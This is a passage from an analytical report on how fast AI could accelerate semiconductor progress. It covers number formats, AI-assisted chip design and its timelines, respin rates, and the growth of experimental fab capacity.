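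NVIDIA used less computation to check its 550-billion-weight model, with a test similar to a short loop in a chip factory. At three points during training, engineers copied the model and trained each copy in 16 bits for another 74 billion tokens. Together, the three copies used about 1% as many tokens as the full run. However, each had already trained in 4 bits for trillions of tokens, so the test could not show exactly how a model trained in 16 bits from the start would have turned out.

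Training runs are a much less rigid limit than wafer fabrication, because using more GPUs can shorten a single run, up to a point. Better chips also make the next run cheaper. The main risk is that new number formats will need tests on models near the largest size, and those tests have been getting more expensive.

Research on chip architecture and number formats still requires making some chips. NVIDIA published the idea of giving each small group of numbers its own scale factor in 2021, built it into a test chip on TSMC's 5-nanometer process and used a version of it in Blackwell in 2024. The test chip measured 0.153 square millimeters, so a single wafer has room for hundreds of thousands of them, but the designers still had to wait for the factory to make it. Design work costs far more than silicon at this stage. Dally (2026) estimates that designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years.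 At the average cost of research staff in the US semiconductor industry, that is about $1 billion, more than 30 times the price of a mask set.

### How much room is left

Further improvements to matrix instructions would add little efficiency. According to Dally, the overhead of fetching and decoding instructions has fallen to about 11% in current GPUs, so removing all of it would improve efficiency by only about a tenth.

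Number formats have already provided most of their savings too. Going from FP32 to FP4 cut the one-bit products in each multiplication from 576 to 4, a factor of 144. Cutting those 4 products to 1 would save only another factor of four. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that formats can keep shrinking as they have. Dally expects them to shrink to "quite a bit less than four bits" but agrees that "some of the easy things have been mined."

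A number stored separately needs at least one bit. Dally notes that compressing many numbers together can bring the average below one bit. If 90% of weights were 0 and the rest were 1, for example, a computer could store them in 0.47 bits each. This would reduce memory traffic, but the chip would have to unpack the numbers before using them.

The energy use of an experimental NVIDIA chip gives a rough idea of how much energy shorter number formats could still save. Arithmetic took 47% of the energy, and moving data took almost all the rest. If numbers shrank from 4 bits to 2, arithmetic might need a quarter as much energy and data movement half as much, so the total would fall to 38% of its original level and efficiency would rise 2.6-fold. Shrinking them to 1 bit would raise efficiency about sixfold. These are upper limits, because they assume that every number can shrink without loss of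 accuracy.

If developers could learn to use only one weight in every four instead of two, sparsity would contribute another factor of two. Combined with removing the remaining instruction overhead, this would bring the total gain to about 6-fold with 2-bit numbers and 14-fold with 1-bit numbers. At the recent pace of one doubling every 1.7 years, that equals between 4 and 6.5 years of progress. New ideas could add to it, since nobody in 2012 would have listed everything that worked by 2022.

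Memory could prevent users from getting the full benefit. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the rate at which GPUs can read data from memory doubles only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, growing about eightfold in ten years, while 16-bit arithmetic became about 127 times faster. Faster arithmetic does little for a chatbot that spends most of its time reading weights from memory. Faster memory chips depend partly on better manufacturing, which requires experiments on wafers.

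Designers can also specialize chips further, but they increasingly have to sacrifice other capabilities to do so. In Epoch AI's data, the GB300 is faster than the GB200 at 4-bit arithmetic but does only 160 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, compared with 5,000 trillion for the GB200. NVIDIA can make such a trade only once for each function it removes. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) argues that specialization is worthwhile only while the targeted calculation remains a large and stable part of the work. But models can change faster than chips. Dally says that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, which had a new way of relating words to each other, a chip hardwired for the older method could not have adapted.

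The argument that one open route is enough therefore holds for chips only while architecture can still improve. AI designers might find the remaining gains in a year or two instead of six, but they would then depend on new nodes and faster memory sooner.

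## Automated circuit design and the wait for first silicon

A better architecture still has to become a physical chip. Designing a complex chip takes about two years, and AI agents have produced small designs in hours or days. If AI could design an advanced chip in a week, a company would still wait about nine months for tested chips, and more than 16 months if the first version needed correcting. Today, it takes about 32 months to get from the start of design to tested chips, or about 42 months with a correction.

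### From specification to first silicon

Engineers start with a specification, which lists what the chip must do, how fast and with how much power. They then write code that describes what the circuit does at each tick of its clock. In functional verification, they run test programs on the simulated circuit and compare the results with those of a simpler reference model. Software then turns the code into a layout, which engineers revise until it meets its targets and is ready for tape-out.

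| Stage | Time | Cost | Pure computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic design and verification | 12 to 14 months | verification alone is often more than half of total spending | yes |
| Specification and layout | the other 10 to 12 months | part of the rest | yes |
| Masks | about 10 days each, with many made at once | more than $30 million per set | no |
| Factory | 3 to 4 months | $20,000 to $30,000 per wafer | no |
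| Packaging | about a month (assumed) | varies | no |
| Testing | about 3 months for a recent AI chip | varies | partly |

The design times come from Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese analysis that draws on expert interviews. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) gives the verification share and puts the total cost of a leading-edge chip at well over $400 million. The mask and factory figures are the ones given earlier for advanced nodes.

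Pure computation can also be slow. According to Huxiu, a change that looks good after the code is converted into gates may turn out worse after layout, and finding out can take days of computer time.

### Layout by reinforcement learning

AI first drew wide attention in chip design for layout. In 2021, Google researchers described in *Nature* the system now called AlphaChip, which places a chip's large blocks one at a time. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a score. Layouts score higher when they have short wires and little crowding. Google reported that AlphaChip produced layouts at least as good as its engineers' in under six hours. Google says it has used the method in several generations of its own AI chips, so some of these layouts have been manufactured.

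Other researchers disputed how much AlphaChip improves on older software. In 2023, a team at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that conventional programs often did better. Google answered that the team had not trained the system on earlier layouts and had used far less computing power. *Nature* investigated the paper and published an addendum in 2024 instead of retracting it. Google keeps its chip layouts secret, so outsiders can't repeat the most important comparison. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of automated design, lists AlphaChip as one of many approaches to layout, including language-model agents that operate ordinary design software.

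### What AI agents have designed

Krishna and his co-authors gave their agent a 219-word description of a simple processor, and it produced a finished layout within 12 hours. The agent found its own mistakes by running the same programs on its design and on a trusted simulator. In one test, the design stored a number in the wrong place, and the agent traced the error to instructions that the processor should have discarded after a jump to another part of the program. The processor would be about as fast as a low-end Intel chip from 2011. But the layout is for an academic model of a 7-nanometer process that no factory runs, so nobody could manufacture it as it stands.

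Other automated methods could generate small processors quickly before language models could. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) reports one that generated a processor in under five hours, compared with about 5,000 hours of work for engineers. The processor performed about as well as Intel's 80486SX, from the early 1990s.

The Redwood accelerator from Architect Labs is a larger design. According to Wallstreetcn's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, the company says its tests covered more than 95% of the code and functions in every block, and that it found no faults when it moved the design from simulation to an FPGA. The design runs at 250 megahertz on the FPGA. No factory has made the chip, but the company projects that on Samsung's 8-nanometer process it would have 1.75 times the throughput of a small NVIDIA computer for robots, at a little over half the power.

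*AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, November 2026) describes a processor called Frostbite. In tests before manufacture, it did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional core, and 3.83 times as much on the 15 programs that AI had not tuned for it.

*From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes a competition in which students used language models to write circuits and ordinary design software to check whether each revision was acceptable. Eleven designs passed the final checks, nine of them after mentors and professional engineers finished them. The organizers submitted all eleven for manufacture on a 130-nanometer process, which is more than 20 years old.

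These projects move quickly because their experiments run on computers. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), agents design analog circuits, which handle continuous signals, by repeatedly changing and checking them, for tens to hundreds of rounds. Each round takes a few minutes to tens of minutes. A hundred 20-minute rounds take about 33 hours, while a hundred consecutive four-month factory runs would take about 33 years.

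Broader tests show more failures than the demonstrations do. In *ChipBench* (2026), published in January, the best multi-agent system solved 37% of the problems, compared with 95% of an older set. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 353 layout tasks and found that they were much better at the concepts than at using the software. Both tests are older than today's best models, which may do considerably better.

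Investors and toolmakers expect the gap to close. Ricursive Intelligence, which the AlphaChip team founded, raised $300 million in January at a $4 billion valuation, according to Huxiu. ChipAgents, whose agents write and check circuits inside customers' existing software, says it serves more than 120 semiconductor companies. Synopsys, one of the three companies that dominate chip design software, plans to release seven design agents by the end of 2026, as Downing (2026) reported in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*. The company is also developing a specialized model with OpenAI.

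### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño, an OpenAI chip for running AI models, is the best example of a manufactured chip designed with AI assistance at an advanced node. OpenAI (2026) announced it in June with Broadcom, which turned the design into a manufacturable chip, and said the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeno inference processor* calls this extremely fast for a custom chip, and Huxiu gives 18 to 24 months as the usual time for chip design.

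The nine months leave out earlier work because they start from the first circuit code, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, to tape-out in November 2025. They also credit the speed to OpenAI's heavy spending and the team's skill.

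OpenAI says AI helped engineers explore designs and shortened verification rounds. AI also made the matrix units 10% smaller and another group of arithmetic circuits 8% smaller. OpenAI has not said how many months AI saved, so the fast schedule is weak evidence about AI's contribution.

The time after tape-out is more informative. OpenAI published its first detailed results in August 2026, nine months after tape-out. Shan and colleagues report that by then engineers had spent about three months testing real chips, and a second version with about 25% better performance per watt was already in the factory. OpenAI plans to begin using Jalapeño by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect production to grow over 2027 and most of the chips to arrive late that year.

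AI also sped up the work on the finished chip. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes how engineers used AI to get three models running well on the chip within two months, although its original plan did not include them. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts.

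### How often first silicon works

First silicon is the first batch of chips made from a new design. If the chips have a serious fault, engineers correct the design and order new masks, a process called a respin. Siemens, a design software company, surveys engineers every two years about how often respins happen. For about 20 years, roughly 30% of projects needed no respin. The share fell to 24% in 2022, according to Siemens' *Part 12*, then to 14% in 2024 and 5% in 2026, according to *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*.

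The latest figure, 5%, represents about 16 people, because Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* had only 320 participants who worked on chips for manufacture. Siemens recruited participants in the same way as in 2024, but more of them now work on processors and AI accelerators, which are especially hard to get right. Comparisons with the years before 2024 are less reliable because Siemens changed its recruitment that year.

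A respin also doesn't always mean that the previous version failed. A Synopsys executive told Semiconductor Engineering, in *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. The first version of Jalapeño already worked, and the second is more efficient.

Wider use of AI has not yet reversed the decline. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of participants use AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% have integrated it broadly. Its definition of AI includes older machine-learning methods. Success might have fallen further without AI, since chips became more complex over the same period.

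### Could better verification prevent most respins?

Tests before tape-out can cover only a tiny part of what a chip might do. Krishna and colleagues' newer agent ran 918,000 tests on an adder for 32-bit numbers, but its two inputs have about 18 billion billion combinations. For the agent's AI accelerator, the team had too few servers to simulate anything longer than 64 tokens of text. Emulators are faster, and NVIDIA's can run trillions of cycles within days. A real chip at two gigahertz runs about 170 trillion cycles in one day, so it can quickly reach faults that years of simulation missed.

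Formal verification avoids this problem by proving that a circuit meets a stated requirement for every possible input. Clarke reports in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that projects that used formal and other advanced methods in 2024 had fewer respins. AI could write many more such proofs. But a proof can't help if the requirement is wrong, and engineers often blame respins on changing or incomplete specifications.

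In the 2024 survey, 86% of projects needed a respin. The Synopsys executive said 70% of respins came from design errors, which he linked to changed or misunderstood specifications. As a rough estimate, then, 60% of all projects had such an error. If none of these chips had any other serious flaw, perfect checking of the logic would have raised first-silicon success from 14% to about 74%.

However, Siemens notes that several flaws can contribute to the same respin. If design errors and other flaws occurred independently, about 40% of projects had no design errors and 35% had no other flaws, since 0.40 × 0.35 gives the 14% that succeeded. Removing every design error would then have raised success only from 14% to 35%, preventing about a quarter of respins. Perfect logic would therefore have prevented between a quarter and 70% of respins, but probably not most of them, since flaws often overlap.

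AI could do better if it also checked how the parts work together. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* explains that a chip can fail even if each block passes its tests, when hardware, software and power interact. For example, if thousands of arithmetic units start at the same moment, the voltage can dip and make a circuit elsewhere miss its deadline. Better simulation could catch many such problems, but it is less likely to catch faults that depend on the factory, such as low yield, poor reliability or analog circuits that behave differently from their models. Clarke reports that yield and reliability problems were a growing cause of respins in 2024.

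### A new chip with one week of design

The next table compares the time it takes to get a new chip today with the time it would take if AI did all the design work in a week. It assumes that the first masks take half a month and the factory takes four months. The later masks arrive while the wafers are already in the factory.

| Stage | Months today | Months with design in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Specification to tape-out | 24 | 0.25 |
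| First masks | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Factory | 4 | 4 |
| Packaging | 1 | 1 |
| Testing | 3 | 3 |
| **Total to a tested first version** | **32.5** | **8.75** |
| Correcting the design | 2 | 0.25 |
| Masks, factory and packaging again | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Testing again | 2 | 2 |
| **Total to a tested second version** | **42** | **16.5** |

The packaging time, the correction and the second round of testing are assumptions. The 8.5 months from tape-out to the end of the first tests is close to Jalapeño's nine months.

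Automated design cuts the time to a working chip by a factor of 3.7 if the first version works and 2.5 if it needs one respin. The respin accounts for 23% of the total time today, but 47% once design takes a week. Companies would therefore have a stronger reason to keep checking the design before tape-out. Since a respin would then take 7.75 months, an extra month of simulation would save time on average if it lowered the chance of a respin by more than about 13 percentage points.

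Some of the remaining time could also shrink. If the factory gave the wafers priority and finished them in two months, the second version would be ready after 12.5 months. If AI also cut each round of testing to one month, the wait would fall to 9.5 months. Engineers can also set aside some wafers that have transistors but no wires yet. If a fault affects only the wiring, they can save more time by adding corrected wires to those wafers.

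Mass production also delays the feedback loop between chips and AI. Forethought allows "many months" for printing a stock of new chips. If Jalapeño's production goes as Shan and colleagues expect, most of its first chips will arrive about two years after tape-out.

A shorter wait would still make the chips more useful. Huxiu points out that designers have to predict years ahead what AI models will need, and sometimes the models change before the chip is ready. A company that waited 16 months instead of 42 would not have to predict nearly as far ahead.

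Cheap design would also let companies test more ideas at once. The $400 million that one leading-edge chip costs today would pay for about 13 sets of masks at $30 million each. A company could send several competing designs to the factory together and keep the best, if the factory had room for them.

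## Whether experimental capacity can grow along with AI

Most of the ceilings on research speed calculated so far hold physical inputs fixed. But chip companies add cleanrooms and machines every year, and they would probably add more if AI made each experiment more valuable. As long as physical inputs keep growing, chips can keep improving, even if experiments are scarce. For progress to keep accelerating, though, experimental capacity would have to grow faster and faster, which is much harder.

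### From more wafers to better chips

Under the strict formula, if thinking is unlimited, annual research is proportional to K, the supply of physical inputs. If K grows at a steady rate g, cumulative research eventually grows at g too, and performance per dollar grows at r × g. With r at 5.2, if physical inputs grow 5% a year, performance per dollar grows 26% a year and doubles every 32 months. If they grow 17% a year, it grows 88% a year and doubles about every nine months.

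α and ρ determine how far research speed jumps when thinking becomes abundant, but they don't affect these eventual rates of progress. Chip research would also reach the 26% rate without any AI if labor and physical inputs both grew by 5% a year. So if physical inputs keep growing at 5%, unlimited thinking gives chip progress a large boost that gradually wears off.

It could take decades to wear off. Suppose that cumulative research now grows by 5% a year, and that unlimited thinking suddenly makes annual research 14 times larger, the ceiling for semiconductor companies at a ρ of −0.4. Performance per dollar would then double at these intervals:

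| Years after the jump | Physical inputs fixed | Growing 5% a year | Growing 17% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 5 | 10 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 18 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 20 | 34 months | 21 months | 9 months |
| Eventually | longer and longer | 32 months | 9 months |

The early figures are much too optimistic because they leave out the wait for wafers and hold r at 5.2, even though five years at this pace would make chips more than 2,000 times better per dollar. The differences between the columns are more informative. Growth in physical inputs matters fairly little in the first five years, but it largely determines the pace after 20 years.

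For progress to accelerate indefinitely, better chips would have to lead to more experiments. Each doubling of performance takes about 14% more research than the one before, so doublings get shorter only if each one brings more than 14% extra experimental capacity. As doublings get shorter, there is less time to add that capacity. If performance doubled every three months, capacity would have to grow by about 70% a year just to maintain that pace. If r fell to 2, each doubling would require 41% more capacity.

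### How fast research has grown before

The 17% is Davidson's guess at how fast spending on chip research would grow once investors recognized what AI was worth. Davidson's takeoff speeds report bases it on several comparisons, all adjusted for inflation:

| Research spending | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| US defense, 1950–1962 | 15% |
| US civilian research, 1950–1966 | 17% |
| US space research, 1954–1966 | 36% |
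| ASML, 2016–2021 | 17% |
| NVIDIA, 2016–2021 | 19% |
| TSMC | 4% to 5% |

Davidson would be surprised by growth below 8% or above 35%. With unlimited thinking, performance per dollar would eventually double every 20 months at the low end of that range and every five months at the high end. He notes that the number of papers about COVID-19 grew almost 100-fold in the first half of 2020, which shows how quickly scientists can change fields, but he doubts that the newcomers contributed as much as the experts. The comparison is also limited because expanding chip experiments may require new cleanrooms, while writing more papers doesn't.

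These figures include spending on people as well as equipment, so they are an uncertain guide to the growth of experiments. NVIDIA can expand its research by hiring engineers and buying computers. TSMC, which develops its processes on wafers, had the slowest growth of the three companies, even though its capital spending grew by about 35% a year between 2018 and 2022. It could evidently buy machines quickly, but most were probably for production.

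ASML's recent results show a similar gap between growth in sales and in research spending. Its sales rose 56%, from €7.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (ASML, 2025) to €11.7 billion a year later. Yet the company expected to spend around €1.2 billion on research and development that quarter, about the same as its quarterly average for 2025 (ASML, 2026). This may be because a company with more orders than it can fill has good reason to focus on production.

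Abundant thinking would change that incentive because, under the strict formula with a physical share of 34% and a ρ of −0.4, an extra experiment would add about 42 times as much research as it does now. Semiconductor companies could also shift the money they spend on research salaries to experiments. This would increase physical inputs 2.9-fold, equal to about six years of growth at 17%. Davidson worries that his model is too conservative because it leaves out a one-time jump in research spending.

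Spending on chip research could not grow at 17% a year forever. Davidson's model stops the growth when spending reaches 3% of world output, which was about $2.5 trillion a year when he wrote. That is 35 times the spending he started from, and reaching it would take about 20 years.

### Building research factories

Davidson found estimates that a chip factory takes two to five years to build. If the world could double its number of factories in that time, capacity would grow by 14% to 35% a year. He considers this assumption aggressive, because every existing factory would have to supply enough expertise to start another.

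A research factory can be smaller. imec's newest research line took 21 months from announcement to an open cleanroom. Tesla is trying to move faster. It plans to spend roughly $3 billion on a Texas research factory that can process a few thousand wafers a month, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla to Spend $3 Billion on Chip Fab, Taps Intel for Support* (2026). It broke ground in April 2026. Alex (2026) reports in *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* that by October Tesla had ordered most of the initial equipment and hoped to make a first working test chip in May or June 2027.

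That would be only about 14 months after construction began, and the schedule looks optimistic. The first test chip may contain simple SRAM, the type of memory that Rapidus reportedly still could not make 17 months after its first wafers entered the line. Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI Chip Project to Kick Off in Texas* (2026) points out that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has no background in chip production and a history of missing his own deadlines. Intel's help may make a difference, since Musk plans to use its 14A process for the large production plant planned to follow, but Intel has not finished developing 14A.

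If the factory works and processes 3,000 wafers a month, engineers could run more than 90 comparisons a month, each using the 32 wafers needed to detect a two-point improvement in yield. Semiconductor companies spent $31.1 billion on research labor in the United States in 2021, which would pay for ten such factories.

### Competing for machines

Ten new research factories a year would need machines that are already in short supply. In July 2026, ASML said it could make around 65 ordinary EUV machines that year. It planned to raise this by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring annual output to about 110. If each research factory needed two EUV machines, ten new factories a year would need 20 machines, almost a third of the 2026 output.

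Chipmakers want more machines than this for production alone. By October, ASML was warning that even the two increases would not fully meet demand (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Customers were already trying to place orders for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*).

In a shortage, some of the extra spending goes to suppliers' profits. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, ASML's sales grew by 56% and its gross margin rose from 51.6% to 57.5%, so its production costs grew by only about 37%. Gore-Langton attributes part of the higher margin to sales of upgrades for existing machines, so higher prices may not be the main cause. Still, measuring experimental capacity by spending could overestimate its growth.

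Converting production lines to research would avoid much of the wait. Davidson found that munitions production in the Second World War mostly grew by 20% to 45% a year in the countries involved. He expects chip production to grow more slowly, partly because ordinary factories can't be refitted to make advanced chips as they were to make munitions. This objection is weaker for research, because a chip factory already has most of the machines a research line needs. Intel said in 2018 that about 80% of its equipment could move between one process and the next.

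In 2021, only 16% of semiconductor companies' capital investment in the United States went to research, so moving a tenth of the rest to research would increase research investment by about half.

The main cost of conversion is lost production. At $20,000 to $30,000 per wafer, a company that used 3,000 advanced wafers a month for experiments would give up $60 million to $90 million in monthly sales and supply fewer chips for running AI. For a new node, it might still have to wait for machines that no production line has yet, such as a new type of lithography machine.

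### What robots could add

Even if AI did all of a chip company's office work, experimental capacity might grow only slightly faster. Better planning could prevent mistakes and shorten the gaps between jobs, but people would still have to build the cleanroom, assemble the machines and connect the pipes. Concrete takes about a month to reach its intended strength, and some failures appear only after a machine has run for weeks. ASML's suppliers would also have to expand, and one missing part can delay a whole machine.

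If AI raised the growth rate of physical inputs by only a quarter, from 5% to 6.25% a year, performance per dollar would eventually grow by about 32% a year instead of 26%.

Robots would help more with maintenance, repairs and building new equipment than with moving wafers between machines, which automated vehicles already do in modern factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will first direct human workers, and that robots will later run factories by themselves. It says that making millions of humanoid robots would take years, even after someone develops a perfect one.

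Chip research could benefit long before millions of robots exist. Semiconductor companies had about 10,000 research technicians in the United States in 2021, so 10,000 capable robots could roughly double that workforce. Laboratories would probably be among the first buyers, since leaving a High NA machine idle wastes far more money than a robot is likely to cost. Toolmakers and their suppliers would need many more robots, because they do more hands-on work and would have to expand before the laboratories could.

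The first stage might matter more in the near term. If AI could guide a newly hired technician through a difficult repair, a shortage of experienced staff would no longer limit how many machines a laboratory could run. The supply of new machines would still grow slowly until AI or robots sped up the work at ASML and its suppliers. Experimental capacity could therefore plausibly grow 10% to 20% a year without capable robots, after an initial jump from converted lines and redirected salaries. Growth well above 35% would probably require robots that can build chip-making tools and the factories that supply the tools' parts.

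### More experiments or faster ones

Most of this growth would let researchers run more experiments at once, but wouldn't make each one finish sooner. Leaving new machines partly idle would shorten each run by reducing the time spent waiting for a machine. At 17% growth, about two years of expansion would provide the 42% more machines that cut an 80-day run to 45 days in the earlier example. Extra machines can't shorten a run any further once the waiting is gone, but the number of experiments could keep doubling about every four years.

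Tesla hopes to save time by putting mask-making, processing and packaging in one building. Keating (2026), in *Tesla Q126 Earnings Call Transcript*, quotes Musk as wanting a "quick iteration loop" but doubts that a single building will help much. The times given earlier support Keating's doubts. Even instant masks would shorten an experiment with an 80-day run by only about a tenth, and they would save no time on the many experiments that reuse existing masks.

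The projection of 88% annual progress is therefore less reliable than the projection of 26%. Davidson estimated r from decades in which research grew fairly slowly and engineers had time to learn from one experiment before planning the next. With 80-day runs, engineers could complete about 12 in sequence per doubling of performance at 26% a year, but fewer than four at 88%. Each round would then have to contribute more than three times as much progress, and the extra wafers would help only if engineers could determine in advance which experiments to run in parallel.
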